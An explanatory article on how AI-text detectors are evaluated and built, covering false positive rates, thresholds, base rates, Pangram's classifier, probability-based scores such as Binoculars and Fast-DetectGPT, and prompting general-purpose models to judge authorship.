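# How well AI-text detectors work, and whether general-purpose language models now match them

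## What a detector decides and how its errors are counted

An AI-text detector is software that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to have one write an essay, a job application or a book review, and teachers, editors and admissions offices have turned to detectors in response. Companies such as Pangram Labs, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell specialised detectors, which only tell AI text from human text. Users can also paste a text into a general-purpose language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini and ask whether a person or an AI wrote it.

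Earlier research dismissed asking a general-purpose model whether a text was written by AI, but Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, report that the strongest models have caught up with specialised detectors. Any measure of how well a detector works depends on what counts as AI text and which mistakes the tester counts. Two detectors with the same published accuracy can differ greatly in how often they wrongly flag human writing as AI.

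### Four kinds of text

A student with an essay due on the causes of the First World War could hand in any of four kinds of text:

- Human text: the student writes the essay from lecture notes, and no model touches it.
- Fully AI text: the student asks a chatbot for 800 words on the causes of the war and hands in the reply.
- Human text that a model has rewritten: the student writes a draft, asks a chatbot to improve the English, and hands in the improved version.
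- AI text that a person has edited: the student asks a chatbot for the essay, then changes the opening, cuts a paragraph and adds a quotation from class.

The two mixed cases are hard to label because a text's ideas and prose can come from different authors. Desai and colleagues define the ideas as what the author decided to say (the claims, the events, the organisation) and the prose as the words used to say it. When a chatbot polishes the student's draft, the ideas stay human but much of the prose becomes the model's. A student can also write up a chatbot's outline unaided, which gives AI ideas in human prose.

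Researchers and companies differ on how much AI involvement makes a text count as AI-written. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in their collection changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's detector applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing exceeds a threshold. According to Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten, while its "mixed" category is for documents that contain both human and AI passages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-generated" for anything a model wrote or revised. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) found that most definitions in earlier papers were broad enough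 to cover paraphrase and translation as well as text generated from a one-line prompt.

Ronacher observed in *Interpreting Pangram* (2026) that people who use a language model as a writing assistant tend to find that Pangram calls their posts 100% AI, even though the posts do not feel that way to them. Whether this is an error depends on how "AI-written" is defined. Pangram may well be right that a model chose the words, but its verdict does not show whose thinking the posts express.

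Calculating error rates requires texts with undisputed labels, so the definitions below use only human text and fully AI text. Anyone running a test that also includes rewrites has to state which verdict on a rewrite counts as correct, and that choice can change the results considerably.

### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors first produce a number. Version 3.1 of Pangram Labs' detector, since replaced, accepted texts of at least 75 words and split each one into shorter stretches called windows (Pangram Labs, 2026). It gave each window a score between 0 and 1 and one of four labels, from "Human-Written" through two grades of "AI-Assisted" to "AI-Generated". GPTZero estimates a probability for each of three categories (human, mixed, AI), reports the most probable one, and adds a low, medium or high confidence rating.

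A score of 0.9 is a detector's output, and it cannot safely be read as a 90% chance that a model wrote the text or as a sign that a model wrote 90% of it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) makes this point about Pangram's percentages, which do not independently establish how much of a text is AI-generated. The chance that a flagged text is AI-generated also depends on how common AI text is in the set of texts it came from, and that information is not available to the detector.

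The verdict can also depend on the length of the text submitted. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) describes an essay of about 5,000 words, written without AI, that Pangram classified as 100% human with high confidence. Pangram classified one section of about 300 words, submitted alone, as 100% AI, also with high confidence. When deBoer broke that section into smaller pieces, Pangram classified them as human. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does mean that an error rate measured on whole essays may not hold for extracts.

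To turn a score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector calls a text AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set the definitions out formally. Let y = 1 for an AI text and y = 0 for a human text, let s be the detector's score, and let τ be the threshold. The detector flags a text when s ≥ τ. Then:

- The false positive rate is FPR = Pr(s ≥ τ | y = 0), the share of human texts that the detector flags as AI.
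- The false negative rate is FNR = Pr(s < τ | y = 1), the share of AI texts that it fails to flag.

The detection rate, which some papers call recall or the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. The FPR is a fraction of the human texts only, and the FNR is a fraction of the AI texts only, so changing the proportion of human to AI texts in a test does not by itself change either rate.

Measuring the FPR requires texts known to be written by humans, which usually means writing from before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues, who studied applications to an American master's programme, had such texts because their records went back to 2020. For later years they could not know which applicants had used AI, and they say they could not meaningfully estimate the FNR on their own data. An institution with an archive of old essays can likewise measure how often a detector wrongly flags its students' writing, but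 not how much AI writing the detector misses.

Evaluators must also decide how to count labels between "human" and "AI". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three detectors, counted a "mixed" verdict on a fully AI passage as a miss, and would have counted one on a human passage as a false positive. When Isley and colleagues counted GPTZero's "mixed" and lower-confidence labels as AI use, the FPR per essay rose about tenfold.

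### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a detector scores ten human texts and ten AI texts. These scores are invented, but the overlap between the two groups is typical of a middling detector.

The human texts score 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.72. The AI texts score 0.30, 0.48, 0.61, 0.78, 0.85, 0.90, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99.

| Threshold | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
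|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 30% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0% | 30% | 85% |

Only the threshold changes from row to row; the detector is the same. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 clears three wrongly flagged human writers but lets three more AI texts through, so accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, stays at 85%. A teacher who wants to avoid false accusations would choose a high threshold, and a website that wants to keep out machine-written spam would choose a low one, but neither could make that choice from the accuracy column. Geng and Poibeau criticize published results for the same reason, since an accuracy of 85% implies a 15% error rate but doesn't show how many of the errors are false accusations and how many are missed AI texts.

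*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that Originality.ai and an open-source method called ImBD had the same accuracy, 0.897. Originality.ai was more biased towards calling text AI, so it detected more of the AI text but also falsely flagged more of the human writing.

Accuracy's second weakness is that it depends on the mix of human and AI texts in the test. If 9,000 of 10,000 essays are human, a program that labels every essay human is 90% accurate, even though it detects none of the 1,000 AI essays.

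Some papers use no threshold and instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. In the invented example, the AI text scores higher in 94 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC is useful for comparing how well detectors rank texts, but it doesn't show how many errors a detector makes at the threshold used to accuse a student. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh text, includes a simple statistical classifier with an AUROC of 0.979. At the study's threshold, it missed about a fifth of the machine text and flagged 2.2% of human passages.

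Another option is to pick the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the FPR. Jabarian and Imas use it to give each detector its best chance, since the companies do not disclose their thresholds and the detectors' scores do not share a common scale. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, Youden's J ranks thresholds exactly as accuracy does. It therefore treats a false accusation and a missed AI text as equally bad, which few schools would accept. In the table above, J is 0.70 at thresholds of both 0.25 and 0.75.

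The detection rate at a fixed FPR is closer to what an institution needs. The tester limits the share of human texts that may be wrongly flagged, often to 1%, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that limit and compares how much AI text each one catches. This can change the comparison considerably. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 82.7% of AI prose at its default threshold, but it also flagged 2.15% of human texts. Held to an FPR of 1%, it caught 62.0%.

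A threshold chosen this way gives the intended FPR only on human text similar to the text used to set it. In the Kazakh study, the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of one batch of human writing and then tried them on new human writing. Methods that need no training on labelled examples flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of the new writing, and the simple statistical classifier flagged 2.2%. A trained classifier left at the default threshold of 0.5 flagged 7.6% of the human passages. That default is not chosen to give a particular FPR, so a user who has not checked it on local writing does not know what FPR it gives.

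### How many of the flags are wrong

A teacher looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely the flag is to be wrong, which is the share of flagged essays that humans wrote. The FPR is instead the share of human-written essays that the detector flags, and the two shares can be very different.

If 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written and 9,000 are human-written, a detector with a detection rate of 97% and an FPR of 1% will, on average, correctly flag 970 AI essays and wrongly flag 90 human ones, so 8.5% of its 1,060 flags are wrong. With an FPR of 0.01%, the expected number of false flags falls to 0.9. If only 100 of the 10,000 essays are AI-written and the FPR is 1%, the detector will, on average, flag 97 AI essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so about half of its flags are wrong.

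| AI essays in 10,000 | FPR | AI essays caught | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 970 | 90 | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 970 | about 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 97 | 99 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 97 | about 1 | 1% |

If π is the base rate (the share of texts that are AI-generated), D the detection rate and F the FPR, then the odds that a flag is correct are π/(1 − π) × D/F. With D = 97% and F = 1%, a flag multiplies the prior odds by 97. With F = 0.01%, it multiplies them by 9,700. Raising the detection rate to 100% would only increase these multipliers to 100 and 10,000. Lowering the FPR can therefore make a flag far more trustworthy than raising the detection rate can, which is why the differences between 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% matter more than they appear to.

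Base rates vary widely in real writing. Isley and colleagues found that in 2025, 56% of applicants to the programme they studied had submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI, compared with almost none in the years before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. A detector's flags are more reliable where AI text is more common. If the detector from the example, which catches 97% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, were used on these pages, about 7% of its flags would be wrong on the most heavily linked sites and fewer than 3% on the least linked.

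The more texts a person submits, the more likely they are to be falsely flagged at least once. Applicants in the study by Isley and colleagues each submitted several essays, and a false flag on any one of them would count against the applicant. The FPR was therefore higher per applicant than per essay. Using the strictest labels, GPTZero falsely flagged 0.8% of pre-ChatGPT applicants and Pangram flagged 0.3%. If a student writes forty essays over a degree, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. At an FPR of 0.01% per essay, it is 0.4%.

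Estimating how much AI text a collection contains is easier than judging individual texts. The share of texts flagged, q, is πD + (1 − π)F, and solving for the base rate gives π = (q − F)/(D − F). In the first row of the table, 10.6% of essays are flagged, and (0.106 − 0.01)/(0.97 − 0.01) gives the true 10%, even though nobody knows which 90 flags are false. Visokay and colleagues use a much more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different languages and types of site. The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used, and when AI text is rare, a small error in F can make the estimate badly wrong.

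### What a count near zero proves

The best detectors now often make no false accusations in tests. This does not prove that their FPR is zero, but the larger the test, the stronger the evidence that it is low.

Suppose the true FPR is p and the test contains n independent human texts. The chance that the detector gets through all of them without an error is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

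(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. This is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the FPR. If the true FPR were 3/n, a test of this size would still produce no false positives about one time in twenty.

Epoch AI ran Pangram and GPTZero on 495 human passages, and neither detector flagged any. The upper bound on each detector's false positive rate is therefore 3/495, or about 0.6%. This is a good result, but it is compatible with six false accusations per thousand human texts, so it cannot by itself distinguish an excellent detector from a decent one. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that Pangram puts version 4's false positive rate at 0.0041%, or about one error in 24,000 documents. To confirm a rate that low, an outside tester would need to run roughly 73,000 human texts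 and see none flagged.

The largest comparison of specialised detectors with general-purpose models, by Desai and colleagues, used 9,687 human texts in English. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. For zero errors the bound is 3/9,687, or about 0.03%. For one error, the calculation uses the chance of seeing at most one:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.74/n, or roughly 0.05%. So the test is compatible with an FPR anywhere up to about 0.03% for Pangram, and from almost zero to about 0.05% for Gemini. The two ranges overlap nearly completely.

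Pangram and Gemini were tested on the same texts, and only one text produced an error from one system but not the other. If the two were equally reliable, that error was as likely to come from Pangram as from Gemini, so it isn't evidence that either is better. Five errors for one system and none for the other would be stronger evidence of a difference, since a fair coin gives five heads in a row only about 3% of the time. But at an error rate of 0.01%, a system would need to judge around 50,000 human texts to make five errors. Desai and colleagues also say that the errors are too rare for a definitive ranking.

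The collection is easily large enough for coarser comparisons. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's FPR of 2.15% corresponds to about 208 false flags on these texts, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference between 208 and one. The order of the systems is uninformative only at the top, where the counts are zero, one or two.

All of these bounds assume that the texts are independent, but often they are not. Ten essays by one person share that person's habits of vocabulary and rhythm. If a detector mistakes those habits for a model's, it will probably flag several of the essays. If it flags none, that is little more evidence of a low error rate than one unflagged essay would be. A test of 9,687 texts by a single author would give a good estimate of how often the detector wrongly flags that author, but very little information about its errors on other people's writing.

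A standard rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of independent texts by dividing the number of texts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of texts per author and ρ measures how strongly the verdicts on one author's texts are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Epoch AI's 495 passages came from 99 authors, five each, and Epoch AI notes that they are "not fully independent". If ρ were 0, all 495 texts would count and the bound would stay at 0.6%. If ρ were 0.25, the sample would be equivalent to about 250 independent texts and the bound would be 1.2%. If ρ were 1, it would be equivalent to only 99 and the bound would be 3%. Because the sample contained no errors, ρ can't be estimated from it, so the bound could be anywhere from 0.6% to 3%.

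Errors can cluster by genre as well. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the same 495 passages, an FPR of about 4%, and 16 of them were fiction. Its FPR was about 10% for fiction, more than double the overall rate, and 1% for both blogs and scientific writing.

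## How specialised detectors and prompted language models reach a verdict

A detector's score can come from the probabilities a language model gives to each word of a text, from a neural network trained on labelled human and AI writing, or from a general-purpose model's answer to a prompt. The method affects which texts a detector gets wrong and whether a user can check the reasons for its verdict.

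### Scores based on word probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Chatbots mostly pick tokens that their model rates as likely, while people choose words to suit their meaning and often use less likely ones. One way to judge whether a chatbot wrote a text is therefore to run it through a language model and check how probable its words were.

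The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of L tokens,

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole text. The exponential of this average is the perplexity. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of 1/2, and 20 if every token had a probability of 1/20. Low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text.

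Perplexity also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "capybara problem", after a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together, so a scoring model without the prompt gives them low probabilities. The perplexity of GPT-4's passage was well above the average for both human and machine text, and a detector relying on perplexity alone would have labelled it human. If a person writes out the numbers from one to a hundred, the text has very low perplexity, and the same detector would label it machine-written.

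Two well-known methods correct for this by comparing the words in the text with the words the model would have expected in the same places. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, do it in three steps:

1. At each position, draw alternative tokens from a model's predictions, leaving the preceding text as it is. The default is 10,000 draws.
2. Calculate the log probability of each set of alternatives.
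3. Calculate how far the real text lies above the average of the alternatives, in standard deviations.

In symbols, d = (log p(x) − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives' log probabilities. Bao and colleagues call d the conditional probability curvature, because a high value means the text is near a peak in probability, where most alternatives are less probable than the words used. Machine text in their tests typically scored about 3 and human text about 0. An earlier method, DetectGPT, made a similar comparison by rewording the passage about a hundred times and scoring each version from scratch, which took about 340 times as long.

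Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models. It divides the text's log perplexity by a quantity called the log cross-perplexity:

log X-PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × log p₂(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. This quantity is high where many different words could plausibly come next, as they could in a text on an odd topic, so dividing by it removes much of the topic's effect. Binoculars flags any text with a ratio below 0.901, so it correctly flagged the capybara passage, which scored 0.73.

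An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose that on an ordinary topic a model always has three candidates for the next word, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A human text of 100 words uses the top candidate 60 times, the second 30 times and the third 10 times. An AI text of the same length uses them 76, 20 and 4 times. On an odd topic, the probability is spread over more candidates, with one at 0.3, another at 0.2 and ten more at 0.05 each. A 100-word AI text on that topic uses the top candidate 45 times, the second 20 times and one of the other ten 35 times. To simplify the arithmetic, both sets of probabilities in the ratio come from the same model.

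| Text | Perplexity | Curvature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, ordinary topic | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| AI, ordinary topic | 2.1 | 3.1 | 0.80 |
| AI, odd topic | 6.8 | 3.3 | 0.88 |

For the AI text on the ordinary topic, the log probability is 76 ln 0.6 + 20 ln 0.3 + 4 ln 0.1 = −72.1. Random draws from the model would average −89.8, with a standard deviation of 5.62. The curvature is therefore 17.7/5.62, or 3.1, and the ratio is 72.1/89.8, or 0.80. Any perplexity threshold that separates the first two texts would classify the third as human, but both corrected scores group it with the AI text.

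These scores work best when the scoring model resembles the model that wrote the text. When Bao and colleagues scored text with the same model that had generated it, the average AUROC over five models was 0.989. When they scored it with an older open model instead, the average was 0.968, and on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 it was 0.934. A newer chatbot is trained on different data and writes differently, so the word it ranks first may rank only second or third in the scoring model. In the invented example, that would move the AI text's counts from 76, 20 and 4 towards 60, 30 and 10, and its curvature towards zero. Binoculars uses two Falcon models from 2023.

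One remedy would be to score a text with the newest models themselves, but the companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal the full list of probabilities for the next word. *Glimpse* (2024) describes a way to estimate the missing probabilities. For example, if a model gives 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald" after the word "President", the method estimates how the remaining 0.28 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

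The evidence on how far the older scores have weakened is mixed. In 2024 Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 0.01%. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on text from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to see how well they separated fully AI text from text that was human or only edited by AI. Fast-DetectGPT was right 90.6% of the time, close to Pangram's 92.3%, but Binoculars was right only 31.4% of the time. A program that labelled every text AI would get the same figures as Binoculars, so the threshold may have been badly chosen. Several of the *EditLens* researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells a competing detector.

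### Classifiers trained on labelled text

A trained classifier learns the differences between human and AI writing from examples. Pangram is the best-documented commercial detector of this kind because the company has published much of its method.

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) describes how Pangram Labs builds its training data. The company starts with human writing from before 2022, including reviews, news, student essays, fiction and scientific papers. For each human text, a language model writes a new one on the same topic and of about the same length, which the company calls a synthetic mirror. For a restaurant review, the prompt gives the business's name, the star rating and the word count. For a student essay, one prompt asks for a suitable title and the next asks for an essay with that title. The mirrors prevent a network from separating human and AI texts by subject without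 learning anything about style, as it could if the human texts were all restaurant reviews and the AI texts all history essays.

The network is usually an adapted language model. For the 2025 detector, Masrour and colleagues took Mistral NeMo, an open model with about 12 billion parameters, and added a final layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a verdict. Training adjusts a small set of added weights until the verdicts match the labels as closely as possible.

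The next step is hard negative mining, which Emi and Spero introduced for Pangram in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). The company runs the trained detector over a large body of human text, where every flag is an error. It adds the wrongly flagged texts and their AI mirrors to the training data and retrains the detector. Most human text is already easy for the network to classify, so adding more of it would help little. The errors show where the detector draws the line between human and AI text in the wrong place. Emi and Spero credit the method with reducing the FPR by orders of magnitude on types of writing with plenty of human examples, such as reviews.

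### How an edited text gets its label

Pangram Labs also has language models make partial edits to human texts, as Ronacher explains in summarising the method behind version 4. These need a different kind of label, because a corrected comma and a complete rewrite are both edits. Thai and colleagues measured the amount of change by comparing each edited text with its original, using a method called soft n-grams:

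1. List every phrase within a chosen range of lengths in the original and in the edited text, including overlapping phrases.
2. Convert each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. Count the phrases in the edited text that are close enough in meaning to at least one phrase in the original.
4. Divide that count by the number of phrases in the edited text.

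A soft comparison may match "rigid promises" in the original with "inflexible commitments" in the edited version, while an exact comparison would not. If 190 of the edited text's 200 phrases have a match, the similarity is 0.95 and the amount of change is 0.05. Thai and colleagues set the minimum for the AI-edited label at 0.06 after inspecting edits by hand, so this text would still count as human. If only 150 phrases had a match, the change would be 0.25 and the text would count as AI-edited. According to Desai and colleagues, soft n-gram matching also determines when Pangram 4.1 applies its "AI-assisted" label.

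The measure ignores deletions. If a chatbot cuts an essay in half without rewording anything, every remaining phrase still has a match, so the measured change is zero. Three people with long experience of AI text compared pairs of edited passages and picked the one in each pair with more AI editing. Their choices agreed moderately well with the soft n-gram scores (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement).

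Texts can be compared in this way only while building the training data. A teacher has the submitted essay but not the draft, so the trained network must estimate how much the text was edited from the final wording alone. In effect, it predicts the average change for texts that read like the submitted one. Two students who hand in the same words get the same score, even if one started from a rough draft and the other from a nearly finished one.

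Pangram Labs illustrated the scores with a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. After ChatGPT cleaned it up for a literary journal, Pangram 3.0 scored it 0.52 and labelled it "lightly edited". When ChatGPT was asked for more vibrant language, the result scored 0.79 and was labelled "moderately edited". ChatGPT's rewrite in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89 and was labelled fully AI.

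### From segments to a document verdict in Pangram 4

*Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026) goes through the company's model card, which describes how the current system works. Pangram 4 splits a long text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and estimates whether each token is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It averages the estimates where windows overlap, and another model then finds the most likely sequence of labels for the whole document. Finally, the system rounds the labelled stretches to sentence boundaries, with a minimum length of about two sentences, so a lone AI sentence in a human paragraph tends to take the label of its neighbours.

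The verdict on a document is "Human" if at least 90% of its characters are labelled human, "AI" if at least 80% are labelled AI-generated, and "Mixed" otherwise. An essay with 85% of its characters labelled human is therefore "Mixed".

Each segment also gets a score, equal to the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted". Segments with the same score can therefore have very different results. A score of 0.5 could mean that the network assigns all the probability to "AI-assisted" (a person wrote the passage and a model edited it) or splits it evenly between fully human and fully AI.

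Because each estimate uses the surrounding text, a sentence's label can change when its neighbours change. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* reports trials in which Pangram 4.1 did this to sentences that were themselves unchanged. In another trial, Pangram classified an article as 93% human although it contained passages explicitly credited to ChatGPT. The article also included references and editorial material, which made it difficult to classify, but the result would have misled a user who wanted to know which passages came from ChatGPT.

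### The company's error rates

The company claims a false positive rate of 0.0041% for Pangram 4, and *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) also reports a false negative rate of 0.3396%. According to Utomo's account of the model card, the detector wrongly flagged 41 of one million human web texts and missed 1,766 of 519,993 AI texts from 26 models, which gives these two rates. It misses a larger share of AI text in some other languages, including 5.3% in Urdu.

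With 41 errors in a million texts, the true FPR on this kind of text is probably between about 0.003% and 0.006%. The choice of texts is a bigger source of doubt than chance. The human texts came from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, and Thai and colleagues had trained EditLens partly on the educational section of the same collection. A detector may do better on writing similar to its training data than on a student's essay or a poem. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reported an FPR of 0.02% on English academic writing and 0.49% on poetry in an earlier set of company tests.

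The technical report's AUROC of 0.9916 is too low to fit these error rates. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI text while flagging 0.0041% of human text must have an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the same texts. The company must have calculated the AUROC on other texts or from a different score, so the three figures don't come from a single test.

Outside evidence is consistent with a very low false positive rate but can't confirm Pangram's exact figure. *IdeaLens* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, and the detector flagged none. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the false positive rate is 0.03%, about seven times the company's figure.

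### Small open detectors

Anyone can download a trained detector and run it on a laptop, which costs nothing per text and keeps the text private. Goedecke (2026) wanted a detector that could check web pages in the background, and tested eight small models on a mixture of public datasets in *Automatically detecting AI text in my browser*. The models detected between 19% and 56% of the text with AI involvement and wrongly flagged between 1.6% and 3.0% of the human text.

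The table shows four of the eight next to Pangram's own figures. The last column shows the result of the base-rate formula for a collection in which 10% of the texts are AI-generated.

| Detector | AI text caught | FPR | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens RoBERTa-large | 56.1% | 2.5% | 29% |
| Gradient | 52.4% | 2.7% | 32% |
| Raschka Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 2.0% | 39% |
| TMR | 19.4% | 1.6% | 43% |
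| Pangram 4 (company's claim) | 99.7% | 0.0041% | 0.04% |

TMR has the lowest FPR of the eight small models, but its flags are the least trustworthy because it catches so little AI text. The comparison with Pangram is rough because Pangram Labs used different texts and Goedecke's AI category is text with AI involvement, which may include lightly edited passages that are harder to catch. But the FPRs differ by a factor of several hundred, which is too much for the choice of texts alone to explain. Goedecke still found the Gradient model good enough for a browser extension, with the caveat that a single flag isn't proof.

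Open detectors also seem easier to fool. *IdeaLens* compared detection rates on AI text before and after it was deliberately disguised, for instance with humanizers, tools that reword AI text to evade detection. On average, the rate fell by 4.9 percentage points for Pangram 4 and by 42.6 points for EditLens-3B, an open model from Pangram Labs.

### Asking a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model needs a prompt but no special training for this task. Researchers call the method zero-shot prompting when the prompt contains no worked examples.

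The prompt that Desai and colleagues used asks for separate judgments on who originated a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. The model has no web access, no other tools and no reference texts. Its answer has to follow a fixed order:

1. A numbered list of the text's major features. Each entry has a short description, the side it favours (human or AI), its strength (low, medium or high), an exact quotation and a reason.
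2. A paragraph that weighs the strong evidence against the weak.
3. The factor or factors that decide the matter.
4. An estimate of the share that AI produced, from 0 to 1, and a label, given separately for ideas and for prose.

The researchers counted an AI share of 0.5 or more as a verdict of AI. If a model gives an essay an AI share of 0.2 for ideas and 0.8 for prose, the verdict is human ideas in AI prose. They applied the same cut-off to Pangram's output, counting AI-assisted text as half AI.

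Asking language models for observations before the verdict made their answers more accurate. The largest reported gain was for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose accuracy in judging whether the ideas came from a person or AI rose by more than 10 percentage points on texts with human ideas in AI prose. The instruction matters most in such cases, when the wording suggests AI but the content suggests a person. It probably helps because a language model generates its answer in order, so the quotations and reasons are already part of its input when it produces the verdict.

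Other prompts give more guidance than the one from Desai and colleagues, which leaves the model to find its own evidence. One in *READER* (2026) includes paired examples, such as human and AI versions of a passage describing image-recognition software. It also lists typical signs of AI writing, including "moreover", an unvarying tone and tidy paragraphs. The model must then give its reasons in two to five sentences that refer to the text, followed by "AI" or "HUMAN". A list of signs may help a weaker model, but it also makes the verdict depend on habits that newer chatbots may lose and that some people have.

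### What each method needs and how it fails

| | Word-probability score | Trained classifier | Prompted general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A language model and a threshold | A large set of labelled human and AI texts | A prompt |
| Explanation | Probabilities of individual words | Usually a label and a score, sometimes for each passage | Quotations and reasons |
| Adjustable threshold | Yes, on the score | Yes, if the user can see the score | Yes, if the prompt asks for a share |
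| Typical errors | Predictable human prose, and text from unfamiliar models | Writing unlike the training data | Misleading clues in the content |

A detector's threshold can be adjusted only if the detector gives a number. Desai and colleagues could hold DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to an FPR of 1% because their prompt asked for a share, but the *READER* prompt allows only two answers, so it has no threshold to adjust. When a detector does give a number, someone has to choose the cut-offs. Pangram 3.3 labelled a segment human if it scored up to 0.25 and AI if it scored 0.75 or more. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) divided the scores of an open EditLens model at 0.16 and 0.63.

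Trained classifiers do well on text like their training data and worse on other text (Thorat, 2026, *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*). EditLens's average score for sorting human, AI-edited and AI-generated text fell modestly, from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails, a genre that Thai and colleagues had left out of training, and to 0.850 on text from a language model they had left out.

When two classifiers disagree, their labels give an editor little help in deciding which is right. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI and ran them through GPTZero, which labelled 108 of them human. Masrour (2026), in *Pangram Space*, acknowledges that networks like Pangram are often "black boxes". Pangram Labs has started to study what happens inside its detector, and its *Seeing in Pangram Space* reports that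 AI texts cluster by the model that wrote them, although the training labels did not name the models. This suggests that the network has picked up real differences in style, but it doesn't explain why a particular student's essay was flagged.

Some developers are building specialised detectors that do give reasons. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents one that highlights suspicious words and comments on each. In one example, someone had replaced letters with lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic character for a Latin T. The detector pointed to the altered words, while Pangram gave the wrong label. The developers picked the example, so it is weak evidence of which detector is more accurate. Showing the evidence is still useful, because a reader who learns about the swapped letters has grounds for suspicion whatever the label.

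The reasons a general-purpose model gives are easier to check, because a reader can look up each quotation and decide whether it supports the claim. But those reasons may not have produced the verdict. Desai and colleagues found that different models mostly cited the same evidence but agreed less often on which piece was decisive. They also examined the argument that a text must be human because it contains a date earlier than the first chatbots. This is poor reasoning, since a model can rewrite an old text and leave the date in place. Claude Opus 5.5 used the argument in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy on prose was 35.4% when it used the argument, compared with 80.3% overall.

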